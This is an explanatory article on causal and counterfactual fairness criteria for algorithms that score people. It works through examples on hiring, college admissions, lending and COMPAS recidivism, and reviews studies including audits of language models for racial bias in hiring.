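# Causal and counterfactual approaches to algorithmic fairness

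## What causal reasoning adds to statistical tests of fairness

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study algorithms that score or sort people for jobs, loans, university places or parole. They ask when such an algorithm wrongs people because of race, sex, age or a similar characteristic, and how to build one that does not. This characteristic is called the protected attribute, written A. The algorithm's output for a person is the predictor, written Ŷ, and the true outcome, such as whether the person repays the loan, is written Y. Many of the field's tests are statistical and compare outputs between groups. Researchers who take causal approaches, which took shape around 2017, ask whether the protected attribute causes the prediction, and by what route.

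Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its hiring algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* that he accuses the software of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. If the software turned out to pass over more Black applicants than white ones, that would be evidence for Mobley's complaint but would not settle it, because the complaint is about what would have happened to him if he had not been Black.

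American courts frame the question similarly. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the central question in any employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had remained the same". The Supreme Court directed judges in *Bostock* (2020) to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", as quoted in the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*.

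*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 language models whether to call back fictional job candidates. The candidates came in pairs with the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the white names by 2.12 percentage points, while every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured the Black names, by up to 3.01 points. This design cleanly measures how a name affects the decision, but it leaves out any effect race may have had earlier on education and work history, because it holds both fixed.

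### Tests that compare groups

The simplest statistical-era rule is unawareness, which bars the algorithm from taking the protected attribute as an input. The rule is weak because other inputs carry the same information. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés that differed only in a passage about community involvement, activities and interests, and asked nine language models to guess the applicant's ethnocultural background. The models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time on average. They always identified it from explicit cues, and from faint ones they did so between 8.6% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. Redaction had therefore failed to hide the attribute, but the cues changed the models' suitability scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100, with no detectable effect on screening.

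Demographic parity looks at the outputs. It requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group, which for a yes-or-no decision means

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that an employer could satisfy demographic parity by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages match. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group. They instead propose equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. Among people with the same true outcome Y, the predictor should predict yes equally often in each group. A perfect predictor passes this test. But the test assumes that the recorded Y is correct. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning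 for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that if police more readily decide that members of a minority have broken parole, a predictor can reproduce that bias and still have equal error rates.

The tests also conflict. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, was racially discriminatory because its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, answered that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for people of every race. As Loftus and colleagues recount, later proofs showed that a score can meet both standards, equal error rates and equal meaning, only in special cases such as perfect prediction.

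Demographic parity and equalized odds are called "observational" criteria because anyone can compute them from the joint distribution of predictor, attribute, features and outcome, without assuming anything about what causes what. Hardt and colleagues chose observational criteria because outsiders often see only the score, and because going further requires assumptions about what the features mean.

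### Seeing and doing

A small example shows what those assumptions can buy. Some US states prohibit discrimination on the basis of past convictions, so here the protected attribute is a prior conviction. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, imagine a pool of applicants, half men and half women, with three variables: gender (G), prior conviction (C) and hiring (H). The causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means direct influence, has three arrows:

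G → C, C → H, G → H.

The arrows represent structural equations, each of which gives a variable's value from its direct causes and unobserved factors. Here C depends on G and U_C, and H depends on G, C and U_H. The U terms are background variables that stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, such as an applicant's luck or the interviewer's mood.

A variable's role in a causal graph depends on the question being asked. Gender is a confounder for the effect of conviction on hiring because it is a common cause of both. When the same graph is used to study discrimination by gender, conviction is a mediator, a variable that carries part of gender's influence to the hiring outcome.

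These are the invented probabilities:

| Gender | Prior conviction | Share of that gender | Chance of being hired |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Men | Yes | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Men | No | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Women | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Women | No | 0.99 | 0.05 |

First compare the hiring rates as they stand. Men make up 99% of the people with convictions and 1% of the people without, so the rates are

- with a conviction: 0.99 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0595
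- without one: 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0515

An auditor who looked only at these would conclude that convictions hardly matter, or even help a little.

Now imagine a trial that hands out convictions at random. In the model this is an intervention, written do(C = 1) or do(C = 0): delete the equation for C, put the chosen value in its place, and leave the other equations alone. The arrow from gender to conviction disappears, so each arm of the trial is half men and half women:

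- do(C = 1): 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.035
- do(C = 0): 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

After adjusting for gender, people without a conviction are more than three times as likely to get the job. The adjustment changes only the weights. The raw rate weights each gender by its share among people with that conviction status, and the adjusted rate by its share in the whole pool. This employer strongly prefers men, and nearly all the convicted applicants are men, so the preference for men hid the penalty for a conviction in the raw rates. Nabi and Shpitser say that the gap is this large partly because the probabilities are extreme.

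A breakdown by gender is enough here because gender is in the data and is the right variable to adjust for. Other confounders may not be recorded, and choosing which variable to adjust for requires causal assumptions that can't be read from the table.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 show why that second condition matters. The university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women, but within departments the rates were roughly equal, and women had applied more often to the most selective departments. The arithmetic of adjusting for department resembles that in the conviction case, but department choice is a mediator because gender influences where people apply. Adjusting for it excludes the effect gender has on admission through department choice, and whether that is appropriate depends on whether one considers that effect acceptable. The original study, as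 Loftus and colleagues quote it, attributed women's movement toward crowded and poorly funded fields to socialisation and education, so one could consider the outcome unfair even if the admissions committees were not at fault.

### The same man without the conviction

Rates under an intervention still describe a population, but the court's question in *Carson* is about one employee. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for the same individual if another variable had been different. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) compute counterfactuals with a three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They call a predictor fair if changing a person's protected attribute in this way does not change the distribution of the prediction.

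Applying the steps to a man with a conviction whom the employer in the example turned down requires a specific equation for hiring. Suppose U_H is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the employer hires a man with a conviction if his U_H is below 0.06 and a man without one if it is below 0.20. This equation reproduces the table.

1. **Infer the background variables** (abduction). He did not get the job, so his number lies somewhere between 0.06 and 1.
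2. **Change the attribute** (action). Set C = 0.
3. **Recompute what follows from it** (prediction). He now gets the job if his number is below 0.20, which has probability (0.20 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), or about 15%.

His gender stays the same because no arrow runs from conviction to gender. If gender were changed instead, the third step would be longer. The model would first compute whether he would have had a conviction as a woman, and then use that result to compute whether he would have got the job. A name-swapping audit skips the first calculation because it leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged.

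The 15% depends on the equation, however, which is a guess. If the employer instead hired a man without a conviction when his number was *above* 0.80, the hiring rate would still be 0.20, in the data and in any randomised trial, but the rejected man's chance would be 0.20 / 0.94, or about 21%. This rule is odd, because the few men who would get the job with a conviction would lose it without one, but its oddness is the only reason to reject it. Loftus and colleagues prove more generally that different structural equations can agree on the result of every intervention and still disagree about individuals, so nobody can test them without further assumptions that are themselves untestable.

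### Two worlds with the same data

A 2017 theorem shows that more data or a cleverer statistic cannot, in general, make the causal model unnecessary. It builds on a pair of imaginary worlds from Hardt and colleagues, which are easiest to picture as a bank scoring loan applicants from two groups of equal size.

In one world, group membership affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment. The best score is income. In the other world, group membership affects repayment directly, and whether someone repays affects their financial record, with some noise. The best score there is the record plus a fixed adjustment that raises one group's score and lowers the other's. Most people would call the second score profiling, but would at least hesitate to say the same of the first.

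Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, repayment and score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. In each world, about 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay, and a person with score r repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)), regardless of group. Including the individual features doesn't help much, because income in the first world has the same statistics as record-plus-adjustment in the second.

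Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, expressed this in terms of causes. Suppose that income is an accepted reason for a lending decision, which they call a "resolving variable". In the first world, the protected attribute affects the score only through income. In the second, it affects the score directly. Both worlds produce the same data, so no observational criterion can always determine whether a predictor discriminates in this sense, even for the most accurate predictor possible.

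The word "always" matters because the two graphs yield the same data only if their parameters have exactly the right values. Such an exact match violates faithfulness, the standard assumption that independences in the data come from missing arrows and not from influences that happen to cancel. Where suitable conditions of this kind hold, data can sometimes reveal this sort of discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues answer that exact cancellation is not unusual in a predictor, since people design predictors to make dependences vanish. That seems right for predictors, but the proof does not show how often a real lending dataset would fit such a pair of graphs.

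### Who supplies the graph

The bank's auditor needs to know how the data came about, and must get that knowledge from outside the data. With a causal graph, an analyst can do things that no observational test allows, such as splitting a raw gap between groups into parts that belong to different mechanisms, as *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) does. But the conclusions depend on whether the graph's arrows are correct. Even the 0.035 and 0.125 in the conviction example hold only because Nabi and Shpitser stipulated that nothing except gender affects both convictions and hiring. If neighbourhood affected both and nobody had recorded it, the two probabilities would generally no longer be identified, meaning that they could not be computed from the observed data given the assumed graph. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this problem, along with the difficulty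 of defining a graph, as a common limitation of causal fairness measures.

Some algorithms try to learn the causal graph from data. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used ones on Adult, a census-derived dataset that records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The first produced a graph with a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths. The second also produced a direct arrow from sex, but no directed path from race to salary. The third left the direction of at least one link undetermined on every path from race, sex or age to salary, and gave a definite path only from marital status. An auditor who ran only one of these algorithms could in good faith report any of three different findings about race and sex.

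It may help to use more than one causal graph. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, generate many plausible graphs within limits set by domain knowledge and report confidence bounds across them. On the Adult and COMPAS data, this method identified well-known biases with high confidence, even with minimal constraints, which is encouraging for cases where the bias is large and familiar. The method still depends on human judgment, because in their synthetic experiments, contrasting assumptions about the domain could support or refute a fairness audit.

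## Counterfactual fairness: would the prediction be the same in another group?

Kusner and colleagues turn the court's question about one employee into a condition on a predictor. Let X stand for everything recorded about a person apart from the protected attribute A. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take,

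P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The left side is the distribution of this person's prediction with A unchanged. The right side is the distribution for the same person after the three-step counterfactual, which changes A and recomputes every feature that A influences.

A weaker rule would require only that the average prediction be the same under do(A = a) and do(A = a′). Kusner and colleagues reject it because an algorithm could satisfy it while discriminating strongly against half the people and strongly in favour of the other half. Even a perfect predictor can violate their own rule, counterfactual fairness. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, who then default on loans more often. A bank that predicted every default correctly would satisfy equalized odds but violate counterfactual fairness, because some borrowers who defaulted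 would have repaid had they belonged to the other group.

### Building a fair predictor

Take an invented university entrance test. Everyone in group A = 1 gets coaching that adds 10 points to their score, and nobody in group A = 0 does, so

X = U + 10A,

where U is the score a person would get without coaching. One applicant has A = 0 and X = 70, so U = 70. Another has A = 1 and X = 75, so U = 65. A university that ranks by X prefers the second applicant. That ranking is not counterfactually fair, because the first applicant would have scored 80 in the other group and the second would have scored 65. If the university ranks by U instead, the order reverses, and nobody's position depends on their group.

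Kusner and colleagues prove a general lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that the protected attribute A does not cause, directly or indirectly. Changing A does not change those variables, so the prediction stays the same.

The university needs to know A to work out U, but the rule of unawareness forbids using A. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that prices by car colour alone overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that uses both colour and race can separate the two reasons for buying a red car and charge only for aggression.

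The lemma treats every effect of A alike. If the 10 points came from better schooling that also helped students at university, ranking by U would still remove them. Path-specific versions of the criterion relax this.

Kusner and colleagues' learning algorithm, FairLearning, needs a dataset and a causal model, which the analyst must supply. For each person in the data, it draws several values of U from the distribution that the model implies for someone with those features and that attribute. It then fits an ordinary predictor of Y to the draws, along with any recorded features that A does not cause. For a new applicant it infers U in the same way and reports the average prediction. The analyst can choose among three levels of assumption:

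- Level 1 uses only recorded features that A does not cause. The analyst needs to know little beyond which variables come before which, but when A is race or sex, few features qualify.
- Level 2 adds unobserved variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the recorded features partly by chance.
- Level 3 makes each feature an exact function of its causes plus an error term, and uses the error terms as inputs. It extracts the most information and needs the strongest assumptions.

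### Changing only the input field

Some methods described as counterfactual do not use a causal model. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) runs a trained classifier twice for each person, with the attribute A set to 0 and then to 1, and averages the two outputs. On three standard datasets, this cut the gap between groups in positive predictions by up to 38%, while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. Arévalo and Oliva describe their use of "counterfactual" as purely operational. Their proof that the averaged prediction is independent of A requires the other features to be independent of A, which is not true of the datasets they used.

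In the coaching example, averaging can make a fair predictor unfair. If the university's predictor is X alone, flipping the field changes nothing, so the 10 points remain in the prediction. If its predictor is X − 10A, which is counterfactually fair, averaging turns it into X − 5. The first applicant then gets 65 but would have got 75 in the other group.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compared flipping only the race recorded for a person with a method that also changes the features race would have affected. They used a language model with 8 billion parameters to infer what else in each record would have differed if the person's race had. They discarded answers that conflicted with a causal graph estimated from the data (23% for COMPAS and 32% for a model of urinary infection risk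 in children). They then used the pairs of original and altered records to adjust the internal activations of a prediction model so that race would affect its predictions less.

Adjustments learned from flipped records usually reduced the measured effect of race more than those learned from the language model's records. But they lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points, compared with at most 2 points for the others, and one of them increased the measured effect of race in the COMPAS data it was learned from. Anderson and colleagues suspect that flipping produces unrealistic records, though the two sets of records also differed in size and filtering. Their approach doesn't require the analyst to write down a causal model, but it still relies on whatever causal assumptions the language model learned in training.

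### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict first-year law school grades from race, sex, earlier grades and scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They believed that race and sex influence both earlier grades and LSAT scores, so there were no inputs they could use for Level 1. For Level 2, they assumed that an unobserved variable, knowledge, affects earlier grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. For Level 3, they predicted each student's earlier grades and LSAT score from race and sex alone, and used the differences between the actual and predicted values as inputs.

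| Predictor | Inputs | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---:|
| Full | Earlier grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | Differences from predicted grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are 5 to 6% higher than the full predictor's. Part of that increase is intended, because the error is measured against actual first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues think are biased by race and sex.

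They also checked whether the two ordinary predictors were counterfactually fair by fitting the Level 2 model to the data, generating students from it with their original and altered race or sex, and comparing the predictions. Changing race changed the predictions, but changing sex barely did, because in the fitted model sex has little effect on earlier grades or the LSAT. The check shows how the predictors behave if the Level 2 model is true, but it doesn't establish whether real students would have had those grades as members of another race.

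### Why no experiment can settle it

The case of the rejected job applicant showed that even a randomised trial cannot distinguish between some rival structural equations. With test scores, researchers cannot observe how a person's two potential scores are related, because they see only one of them.

Silva (2024), one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, works through an example with normally distributed scores in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Suppose scores in both groups follow the standard normal distribution, and a person's two potential scores, one in each group, have correlation ρ. If someone scores x in their own group, their score in the other group would have mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ².

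A person who scores 2 would also score 2 in the other group if ρ = 1. If ρ = 0.5, they would score about 1 on average, with roughly a one in eight chance of reaching 2. Every survey and every randomised trial would give the same results in both cases. Yet a predictor that reports the score is counterfactually fair if ρ = 1 and unfair if ρ = 0.5.

Kusner and colleagues advise treating the untestable parts of a model as conjectures and revising them if new measurements contradict them. Silva favours more work on computing the range of answers consistent with the data.

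Valério and colleagues put intervals around a fairness audit to reflect uncertainty about the causal graph. For each plausible graph, they calculate the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if their attribute changed. In a synthetic test of a logistic regression classifier, this share averaged 21% when they placed no limits on the graphs, with a 95% interval from 0 to 60%. When they specified that the attribute comes before the two other features, the average rose to 58%, with an interval from 50 to 67%. When they instead forbade an arrow from the attribute to one of those features, it fell to 0.4%.

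To isolate the effect of the graph, Valério and colleagues compute one exact counterfactual per person for each graph, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about ρ.

### Is it just demographic parity?

The causal model is hard to justify, but Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to a simpler test, demographic parity. They assume that U is independent of A, so a predictor built on U has the same distribution in every group and satisfies demographic parity. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity, treat its output as the estimate of U, and let the final predictor return that estimate. Changing A does not change the estimate, so the prediction is the same in every group.

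Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the basic case, where A and U are unconfounded and the predictor uses only U. It may not imply parity when the predictor uses other variables. For example, an applicant's race does not cause their mother's race, so a predictor can use the mother's race and still satisfy the definition, unless the analyst has listed that as protected too. Kusner and colleagues recommend listing it, but the definition does not require it.

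Silva rejects the converse. Labelling a predictor's output U does not make it a cause of anyone's score or determine what that person would have scored in another group. The case of the two potential scores is a counterexample. A predictor that outputs the score satisfies demographic parity exactly, since both groups have the same distribution of scores, yet it is counterfactually unfair when ρ = 0.5.

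Silva's argument is stronger. Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider a setting where they are given only a predictor and may choose the causal model. They show that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, there is always some causal model under which it counts as counterfactually fair. But someone checking whether the predictor is fair to actual applicants cannot choose the model so freely.

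The two criteria coincide under strong enough assumptions. In the coaching example, a weighted sum of X and A satisfies parity only if it is a multiple of X − 10A, which equals U because everyone gains exactly 10 points.

Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments still matter to anyone whose real goal is parity. One of their benchmark methods takes a student's rank within their own group and assigns the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. On the law school data, its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for their rerun of Level 2. Level 3 had a lower error, 0.908, but its predictions failed a statistical test of parity. The benchmark also keeps students in the same order within each group, which Levels 2 and 3 did not. Silva replies that grades in this dataset are hard to predict, so we should expect different methods to order students differently.

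*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower equivalence. Under its assumptions, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when demographic parity holds among people with the same value of an unobserved variable, such as a student's ability. This variable must be independent of group, and an analyst must be able to recover it exactly from a person's features and group. Chance also affects the features, as when a noisy neighbour disrupts a student's homework.

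Parity across the whole population does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. In the paper's synthetic data, ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other, so a fair predictor has to match high values in one group with low values in the other. A method that enforced only overall parity matched high values with high values, and a quarter of the original model's counterfactual unfairness remained. The paper's own method reduced it to zero but had a larger prediction error.

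The equivalence depends on how the noise is treated. Generali Lince and colleagues redraw the noise in both worlds, so a difference caused only by the neighbour's noise does not count as unfair. Silva's calculation instead keeps the actual score fixed at 2.

### How a fair rule can become a lottery

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study admissions at a college that has limited places and must satisfy a causal fairness criterion. They consider stakeholders who agree on how to rank applicants within each racial group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all, but disagree about how much to value diversity. In the main example, each stakeholder scores applicants by their chance of graduating, plus a bonus (possibly zero) for members of an underrepresented group.

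They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated: every one of these stakeholders would prefer some other policy within the same limit on places. In the college example, the alternative produces both more graduates and a more diverse class. The result also holds for path-specific criteria, which block only chosen routes from race to the decision. "Almost every" is a technical term, and the exceptions are roughly those distributions that depend on an exact numerical coincidence.

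This is because any policy that these stakeholders could not jointly improve on sets a cutoff for each group and admits the applicants above it. A causal criterion imposes many conditions on the two groups, and two cutoffs will satisfy all of them only by coincidence.

In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the damage is extreme. Race affects educational opportunity, which affects academic preparation and test scores, and the committee sees only race and test score. The best counterfactually fair policy admits everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. The argument takes four steps:

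1. Among all combinations of race and score, find the one with the highest chance of admission. Call that chance p, and suppose it belongs to an applicant in group 0.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires p to equal the average chance of the group 1 applicants this person could have been, weighted by how likely each of those is.
3. Nobody's chance is above p, so the average can equal p only if each of those applicants also has chance p. In the simulation this person could have had any score in group 1, so everyone in group 1 has chance p.
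4. Every other applicant in group 0 must also have the average chance of their possible counterparts in group 1, which is p.

The committee gets the same lottery even if it blocks only the path from race through educational opportunity to test scores. If it also knows applicants' ages, and race doesn't affect age, it may base admissions on age but still not on test scores.

Step 3 doesn't apply to the coaching example, because an applicant who scores 70 in group 0 has exactly one counterpart in group 1, with a score of 80. The university can set cutoffs of 70 and 80 and satisfy the criterion. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant shifts to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores differently. In Silva's example, ρ = 1 allows a sensible cutoff. With ρ = 0.5, an applicant's counterpart in the other group could have any score, so a committee that sees only group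 and score must use a lottery. Whether the criterion is usable therefore depends on ρ, which no experiment can measure. A rule based on U would avoid the lottery, but the committee can apply one only if its information reveals U exactly.

The theorem applies to stakeholders who judge a policy by whom it admits. Someone who objects in principle to race influencing a decision might accept fewer graduates and less diversity to prevent it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to specify the desired outcomes, including diversity, and choose the policy expected to achieve them. This approach also requires causal knowledge, because the college has to estimate who would graduate if admitted.

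Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions comes closest to a reply to the theorem. On this view, counterfactual fairness filters the information that goes into a prediction, and the decision can also depend on other considerations. A college can predict first-year grades fairly and then set a minimum intake from some background when it admits students. Silva writes that anyone who expects the criterion by itself to deliver Pareto optimality has "seriously misunderstood it". This reply claims less for the criterion, because a fair prediction followed by a quota may well be a good policy, but the final decision need not be counterfactually fair.

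Silva also considers a harder objection, that a fair prediction may not be good for the person it concerns. Suppose local customers are prejudiced against a business owner because of the owner's ethnicity. A fair score may earn the owner a loan, but the customers' prejudice could still make the business fail and leave the owner with the debt. Silva suggests that a bank could use the ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and rank the rest by the fair score. But Silva mainly argues that institutions should bear more of the burden when these decisions turn out badly. This could mean using public or charitable funds, giving banks tax incentives, or letting students who struggle on a demanding course transfer quickly.

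## Proxies and paths: separating unfair influence from accepted influence

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the protected attribute, whatever causal path it takes. In the Berkeley admissions case, that would include the effect of gender through department choice, which some people would accept and others would not. Kilbertus and colleagues note that women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's after adjusting for department. Whether the university's admissions were unfair therefore depends largely on whether that effect is acceptable, and answering that question requires a criterion that evaluates each path separately.

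### Two opposite presumptions

Kilbertus and colleagues propose two such criteria. A predictor exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows leads from the protected attribute A to the predictor without passing through a resolving variable, meaning one that A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. If department choice is a resolving variable, gender may influence admission through department choice but not directly. If the analyst names no resolving variables, no path may lead from A to the predictor.

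*Proxy discrimination* starts from the other end. Every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy, a variable that A influences, such as a name or the language spoken at home, and that the analyst judges an improper basis for the prediction. A predictor Ŷ is free of proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy P makes no difference, so that for any two values p and p′,

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)).

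This is practical because an employer can easily change the name on an application, while nobody can run a trial that assigns people a race.

Suppose an employer predicts how many hours of training each applicant would need. The inputs are X, the number of mistakes in a written test, and P, which is 1 for applicants who speak another language at home and 0 for the rest. Ethnic group, A, affects home language and also affects the test through schooling. The employer regards home language as a proxy. In Kilbertus and colleagues' linear model,

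X = α_X·A + βP + N_X

Ŷ = λ_P·P + λ_X·X,

where N_X stands for background factors. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Ŷ = (λ_P + λ_X·β)P + λ_X(α_X·A + N_X).

The proxy's influence vanishes when λ_P = −λ_X·β. If speaking another language at home adds 2 mistakes (β = 2) and the employer adds half an hour to the prediction per mistake (λ_X = 0.5), then λ_P = −1, and the employer takes an hour off the prediction for those applicants. Leaving P out of the inputs would not remove the proxy's influence, because the 2 extra mistakes would still add an hour.

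A still affects the prediction through schooling. If worse schooling adds 4 mistakes in group A = 1 (α_X = 4), its members still get 2 extra hours, which the proxy criterion allows. If the employer instead regarded home language as a resolving variable, it would keep the hour that comes from language and remove the 2 hours that come from schooling. For that, the employer needs A as an input. Without A, the obvious way to block the schooling route is to ignore the test, which also discards the accepted influence that passes through it.

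β must be the causal effect of home language on mistakes, and the raw gap between speakers and non-speakers can be very different. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 speak another language at home. The raw gap is then 2 + 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.4 mistakes, because most of the speakers also had the worse schooling. An employer who used 4.4 for β would take off 2.2 hours where 1 was right.

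### "Proxy discrimination" in law

Lawyers and other computer scientists use the term differently. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found definitions based on statistical association, causal effects and intentions. Kilbertus and colleagues require the protected attribute to cause the proxy, which excludes some natural examples. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs might ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness to gather carts and low healthcare costs both reflect good health, and neither causes the other, yet the question works as a proxy.

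In the United States, deliberately using a proxy to harm a group counts as disparate treatment. Unintentional use usually falls under disparate impact, which an employer can defend as a business necessity. Several legal scholars whom Tschantz cites expect that defence to succeed for most predictive models. EU law is potentially stricter. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain that direct discrimination under EU law requires no intent and permits few justifications. It can cover the use of a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. The EU's Court of Justice has held that pregnancy is linked to sex in this way. Weerts and colleagues propose asking whether a model contains such a criterion and whether it applies that criterion to someone's disadvantage.

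Under Kilbertus and colleagues' causal criterion, a model could count as discriminatory because of a variable it barely uses. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's university subject but a lot to years of programming experience. If studying computer science leads to more experience, an intervention on subject still changes the prediction.

### What "everything else" covers

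In *Carson*, the Seventh Circuit gave an example of changing race while "everything else" stays the same. It imagined an employer that ranks its staff every year and keeps Black workers in the top quarter but white workers in the top half. A Black employee at the 60th percentile loses their job, while white employees with the same rank keep theirs.

Nabi and Shpitser translate the phrase into a formula. Let M be a mediator, such as rank or qualifications, and let M(0) be the value it would have if A were 0. Changing the employee's race sets A to 1 in the equation for the decision. Keeping everything else the same leaves M at M(0). On average, the difference this makes is the *natural direct effect*:

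E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)].

Here Y is the decision, and Y(0) is the decision if A were 0 and M took the value it would have when A is 0. The formula excludes any effect of A that reaches the decision through M. If supervisors rank Black workers lower out of prejudice, the natural direct effect excludes that prejudice. Nabi and Shpitser therefore define discrimination more generally, as an effect along whichever paths are unacceptable in a given case.

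Their example is hiring for construction work. Gender (A, with 1 for women) can affect the decision directly, through the number of children an applicant has (M), and through a strength test (W). They consider the first two routes unfair and the strength test a reasonable requirement. Suppose the firm scores applicants, and the equations are

M = 1 + A

W = 60 − 10A − 2M

Y = W − 5A − 3M.

To isolate the unfair routes, let the variables respond along those routes as if the applicant were a woman, and along the accepted route as if the applicant were a man:

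E[Y(1, W(0, M(1)), M(1))] − E[Y(0)].

The first term is the score of someone whom the firm treats as a woman, who has as many children as a woman would, and who is as strong as a man with that many children.

| Applicant | Children | Strength | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Man | 1 | 58 | 55 |
| Woman | 2 | 46 | 35 |
| Only the unfair routes active | 2 | 56 | 45 |

The total effect of gender is 35 − 55 = −20, of which 45 − 55 = −10 is unfair. This −10 is a *path-specific effect*, the part of an attribute's effect that passes through chosen routes. Of the −10, −5 comes directly from gender, −3 comes through children, and −2 arises because having children lowers the strength score. An auditor who computed only the natural direct effect would report −5.

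Some people might accept the −2, since it passes through the strength test. The calculation counts it as unfair because Nabi and Shpitser reject the path through children on the grounds that women's careers should not suffer because they bear children, and the same reason applies here. If the job were in accounting, a strength test would be irrelevant and the whole −20 would be unfair. The graph is the same in each case. Kilbertus and colleagues think that judging every path this way is tedious in practice, and that proxies and resolving variables cover most relevant cases.

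### Fitting a predictor under a constraint

Once the analyst has chosen the unfair paths, Nabi and Shpitser limit the effect along them and look for the model that best fits the data within those limits. They tried this on records of more than 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS scored in 2013 and 2014. Using only the Black and white defendants, they predicted who would reoffend within two years. They assumed that prior convictions are a fair basis for the prediction even if race influences them, so only the direct effect of race counted as discrimination.

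Without a constraint, the direct effect of race was an odds ratio of 1.3, meaning that the predicted odds of reoffending would be 1.3 times as high if a white defendant were Black but had the same convictions. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. When Nabi and Shpitser constrained this effect to between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, compared with 64.0% when they dropped race from the model.

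They also estimated a direct effect of 2.1 for COMPAS itself and called it severely discriminatory. This is weak evidence because Northpointe's model was secret, so they approximated its score from prior convictions, age and gender. A score computed from those inputs has no direct effect of race in their graph. The 2.1 comes from a wider model whose predictions may also depend on race but must match the approximate score on average.

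If police and courts convict Black people more readily for the same conduct, the route through prior convictions is unfair too. Convictions are the only mediator in this graph, so no accepted route would remain, and the analyst would have to constrain the total effect of race. The figure of 1.3 does not include the effect through convictions.

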